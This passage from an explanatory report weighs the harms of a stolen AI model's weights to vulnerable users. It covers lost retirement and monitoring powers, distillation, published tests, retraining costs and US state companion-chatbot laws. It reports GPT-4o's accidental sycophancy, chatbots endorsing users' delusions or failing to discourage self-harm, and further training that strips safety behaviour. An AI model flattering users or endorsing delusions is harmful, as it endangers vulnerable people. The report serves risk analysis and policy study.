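The company can also reverse its mistakes. ChatGPT's users had the April update for about five days at most, so a thief who copied the model on a random day in 2025 would have had only about a 1 in 73 chance of getting it. But anyone using that copy would face the fault until the person running it noticed it and acted. OpenAI had millions of complaining users to alert it, while a stolen model might have a few dozen.

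A company also can't retire a stolen copy. OpenAI retired o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in May 2026, three months after it retired GPT-4o. A person who loved GPT-4o's manner could keep talking to a stolen copy and avoid the distress some ChatGPT users felt when they lost it. But if that person's attachment was already crowding out friends and sleep, it could continue with no break reminders and no retirement date to interrupt it.

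## Whether the holder of a stolen copy could replace what is missing

Someone with a stolen copy of a model could close some of its gaps by training it further and building a new service around it. OpenAI's repairs used written rules, clinicians' judgment, test conversations, computing power and a steady flow of real chats. An outsider could get the rules for free and buy or borrow much of the rest, but would find it very hard to match OpenAI's access to real conversations.

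### Rules and clinicians

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, including the sections on delusions and real-world ties it added in October 2025. The holder of an August copy of GPT-5 could paste those sections into the system prompt in a few minutes. This would probably help somewhat, though less than retraining. OpenAI has published only summaries of its more detailed taxonomies.

OpenAI hasn't released the ideal replies its clinicians wrote or their ratings of the models' replies. The holder could hire other clinicians. If each reply took 20 minutes to write and the clinicians charged $150 an hour, 2,000 replies would cost $100,000. A company could afford that, but a clinician might ask whose model it was, which could expose the theft.

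A cheaper method is to send difficult messages to the current version of ChatGPT and train the copy on its answers. This method, called distillation, could transfer some of what the clinicians taught ChatGPT without the holder seeing their work. It could also transfer any mistakes ChatGPT still makes.

### Published tests

Researchers have published much of what an outsider would need for testing. Moore and colleagues released the code for DelusionEval and its 589 conversation histories, with personal details removed. With their earlier study of chat logs, they released a tool for labeling messages, which includes descriptions of all 28 codes and examples of messages that do and don't fit each one.

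The holder could also use these tools for training by having the copy write several replies to each message and rewarding the ones that don't endorse a delusion. But the labels matched the human majority only 77.9% of the time in the researchers' check, so the model would learn some of the labeler's mistakes. And once a model has trained on the test conversations, a good score on them no longer shows that it would do well with other users. A model could also avoid every listed fault by giving curt replies, which would do little to help a frightened person.

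Moore and colleagues withheld the longer versions of these conversations because they couldn't reliably remove identifying details. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the test in which GPT-5.4 more often failed to discourage self-harm after 350 extra messages. They could write their own long conversations, as Nicholls and colleagues did with an invented user, Lee, but these would include only the user behavior that the writers thought of.

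### Computing power

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, but the finished model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A thief gets the trained model without paying for the computing time used to train it.

Correcting a model's behavior should take far less computing than creating the model. If it took a thousandth as much, it would need 2,100 chip-hours, or 11 days on eight rented chips. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5, and a larger model would need more chips to run and to retrain. Still, anyone with enough hardware to serve the copy to many users could probably find enough to adjust it.

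Skill may be harder to find. OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o more sycophantic in April 2025, despite having its own researchers, graders and test users. A small team could easily improve a stolen copy's responses to delusional users while making its responses to suicidal users worse, and it would have fewer ways to detect the problem.

Many service safeguards don't depend on secret technology. A programmer could add a helpline panel or a break reminder in a day. Age checks and human review cost more and usually require other companies or staff, whom a thief may not want to involve. A parental alert also requires a parent willing to give the operator an email address.

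### Noticing a new harm

Rules and tests help only with harms that somebody has already identified. OpenAI's executives learned partly from users' messages that ChatGPT was drawing people into delusions. At the rate OpenAI estimated in October 2025, a service with 5,000 weekly users would have only three or four with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

An operator who read every chat from three or four vulnerable users still wouldn't see much of a pattern. One user might believe that the chatbot is conscious, another that the police are following him, and a third might have been ill for years. The operator could reasonably treat these cases as unrelated. Someone who sees thousands of such conversations can notice that the chatbot keeps telling different users the same thing.

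A small operator has one advantage over OpenAI, since it can read a larger share of its chats. It might handle a known danger well, for example by checking every message that mentions suicide. It could also learn about newly discovered harms from research and the news, though with a delay. Moore and colleagues sought chat logs from September 2025 to January 2026 and published their analysis in March 2026, a year after OpenAI's executives received the strange emails.

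A holder who waited for others to find problems would still miss those peculiar to the copy. Retraining the model or giving it a new persona might introduce faults that no ChatGPT user had met. An operator hiding from the police also has good reason not to keep logs, and its users might not know where to complain. If people run the copy on their own computers, there may be no operator to see their chats.

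### What developers give up when they publish weights

Once a company lawfully releases an open-weight model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it can no longer add protections or revoke access. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, nobody can roll back all existing copies, developers can't guarantee that users will adopt an update, and further training can remove a model's safety behavior.

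*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to monitor or moderate use as a defining property of downloadable models. By contrast, the maker of a closed model can update its filters, cut off a customer, watch for worrying patterns of use or shut the system down. OpenAI used these powers to withdraw GPT-4o and add Trusted Contact.

After a lawful release, others can still help limit harm. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), monitoring shifts to the sites that distribute the model and the businesses that build products on it. Hosting sites can remove a dangerous variant, which stops many casual users from getting it, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it. The developer can also publish a better version and explain why people should switch.

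OpenAI also published the conversation format it used to train the gpt-oss models, with code and a guide for users. In a long chat, for example, the software should leave out the reasoning the model wrote before its earlier answers. Someone who stole a closed model might have to work out such details, and a mistake could make the copy behave differently from the model OpenAI tested.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects stolen weights to pose similar risks to published ones, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". It notes that thieves wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give companies a reason to be careful. But a copy with no mitigations is the worst case. An unaltered copy of the October version of GPT-5 may be safer for a delusional user than some models that anyone can legally download.

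### Laws on companion chatbots

Where an operator has no wish to rebuild the safeguards, a law might make it do so. Several states now regulate companion chatbots.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Suicide protocol; notice that the chatbot isn't human, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
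| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Suicide protocol; disclosure if a user could mistake the chatbot for a person; annual reports from July 2027 | Suits by injured people |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Suicide protocol, with further steps if the user remains suicidal; annual public report | Private suits |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Suicide protocol that also covers eating disorders; notices every three hours, or hourly for minors | Private suits |
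| New York, Article 48 | January 2027 | Twelve banned features for minors, including flattery and encouraging secrecy | Attorney general; damages, shutdown or destruction of data |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Mostly July 2027 | Age checks, or children's protections for everyone; risk assessments; audits | Public prosecutors, and in some cases harmed children |

A suicide protocol is a procedure for detecting suicidal messages and referring the user to a crisis service. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), the official text of that part of Article 47, requires "reasonable efforts" to do this. An operator might comply by adding a filter and a helpline notice, without changing the model's weights. California will also require operators to report how many referrals they made in the previous year, which would give outsiders a figure missing from OpenAI's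 October announcement.

Adam's Law goes much further for children. Unless a parent changes the settings, the law limits them to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Operators that allow children must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from praising them excessively, claiming to be conscious or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. These rules cover much of what OpenAI tried to teach its models about emotional reliance, so a conscientious operator could also use them as a free list of faults to test for.

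Adults with delusions get much less protection. SB 243 and Article 47 don't mention delusions, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human may do little to help someone who believes it is a conscious machine.

The newer rules could interfere with ChatGPT's safety summaries. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* reports that Article 48 bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or wellbeing from an earlier session. Read literally, this would prevent ChatGPT from using a summary to recall that a teenager was suicidal a week earlier, unless the act makes an exception for safety.

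### Whom the laws can reach

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) places its duties on operators, defined as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. As written, that includes someone in another country who sells Californians access to a stolen copy.

In practice, a prosecutor or a bereaved family would first have to find the holder of the stolen copy, and then a court that could order him to stop or to pay. A fine of $15,000 a day means little to an anonymous operator with no money in the United States. He is also unlikely to send California an annual report on his crisis referrals. Techniques for recognizing a model's descendants, or a watermark hidden in its weights, might help its maker show that an app runs on a stolen copy, but not who owns the app.

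Some operators of stolen models would be easier for courts to reach. A small American company might rent access to a powerful model from a foreign reseller without asking where the model came from. Because the company would have a name, customers and a bank account, a court could enforce the chatbot laws against it even if the reseller stayed out of reach.

The definitions also leave gaps. Article 47, as reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers only systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. A bare copy with no memory between chats might not be covered. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon's definition is similarly narrow, while California's and Washington's are broader and may include general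 assistants. If someone runs a copy alone at home, there is presumably no operator for these laws to hold responsible.

Congress could also override state AI laws, but it had not done so by late November 2026. The leading House bill would preserve protections for minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### How many people a stolen copy would reach

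There is a good case that the missing safeguards would matter little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes potential thieves ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states seeking leading models. A state that wants help with cyberattacks or research has no need to offer the copy to vulnerable users such as lonely teenagers. If 100 engineers used it and showed signs of psychosis or mania as often as ChatGPT's users do, the chance that at least one would show them in a given week would be about 7%.

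A companion business also has easier options than theft. According to estimates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best open-weight models, which are free to download, trail the best closed ones by about a year or less, and a companion app doesn't need the most capable model. An app with millions of customers also has to advertise and take payments, which makes it harder to hide. If the app would otherwise have run on a legally obtained model with equally weak safeguards, the theft adds little harm of this kind.

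The opposite case rests on the size of the market. Moore and colleagues cite a report that the companion app Replika had more than 40 million users in 2025, and an estimate that 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. An app running a stolen model could undercut its competitors because it wouldn't have to recover the cost of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. But it wouldn't have this advantage over competitors that use free open-weight models.

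GPT-4o may be an exception, because an open-weight model that talks differently might not satisfy the users who protested its removal. A stolen copy could attract these users but would lack OpenAI's later safeguards.

If such an app had a million weekly users and the same rates as ChatGPT, about 700 users a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1,500 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The true numbers could well be higher, since people choose a companion app for personal conversation. These users might need a careful reply, and only some of them would get a harmful one.

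The argument that a stolen copy would reach few users seems stronger for the thieves with the most obvious motives, but it is still a judgment about motives and markets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no public record of what thieves do with them.

The most important facts about a holder are whether they offer the copy to the public and for what purpose. A coding service with a million users would probably have fewer intimate conversations than a companion app of the same size. If the holder runs a companion app, it also matters when the snapshot was taken, whether the model has been retrained since, whether the holder reads complaints, and whether they have a business within a court's jurisdiction.

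The holder may also pass the weights on. A spy agency that kept its copy secret would expose few vulnerable people to it, but if the files leaked, many small companion apps could use them. Shutting down the original thief's servers would not affect those apps.
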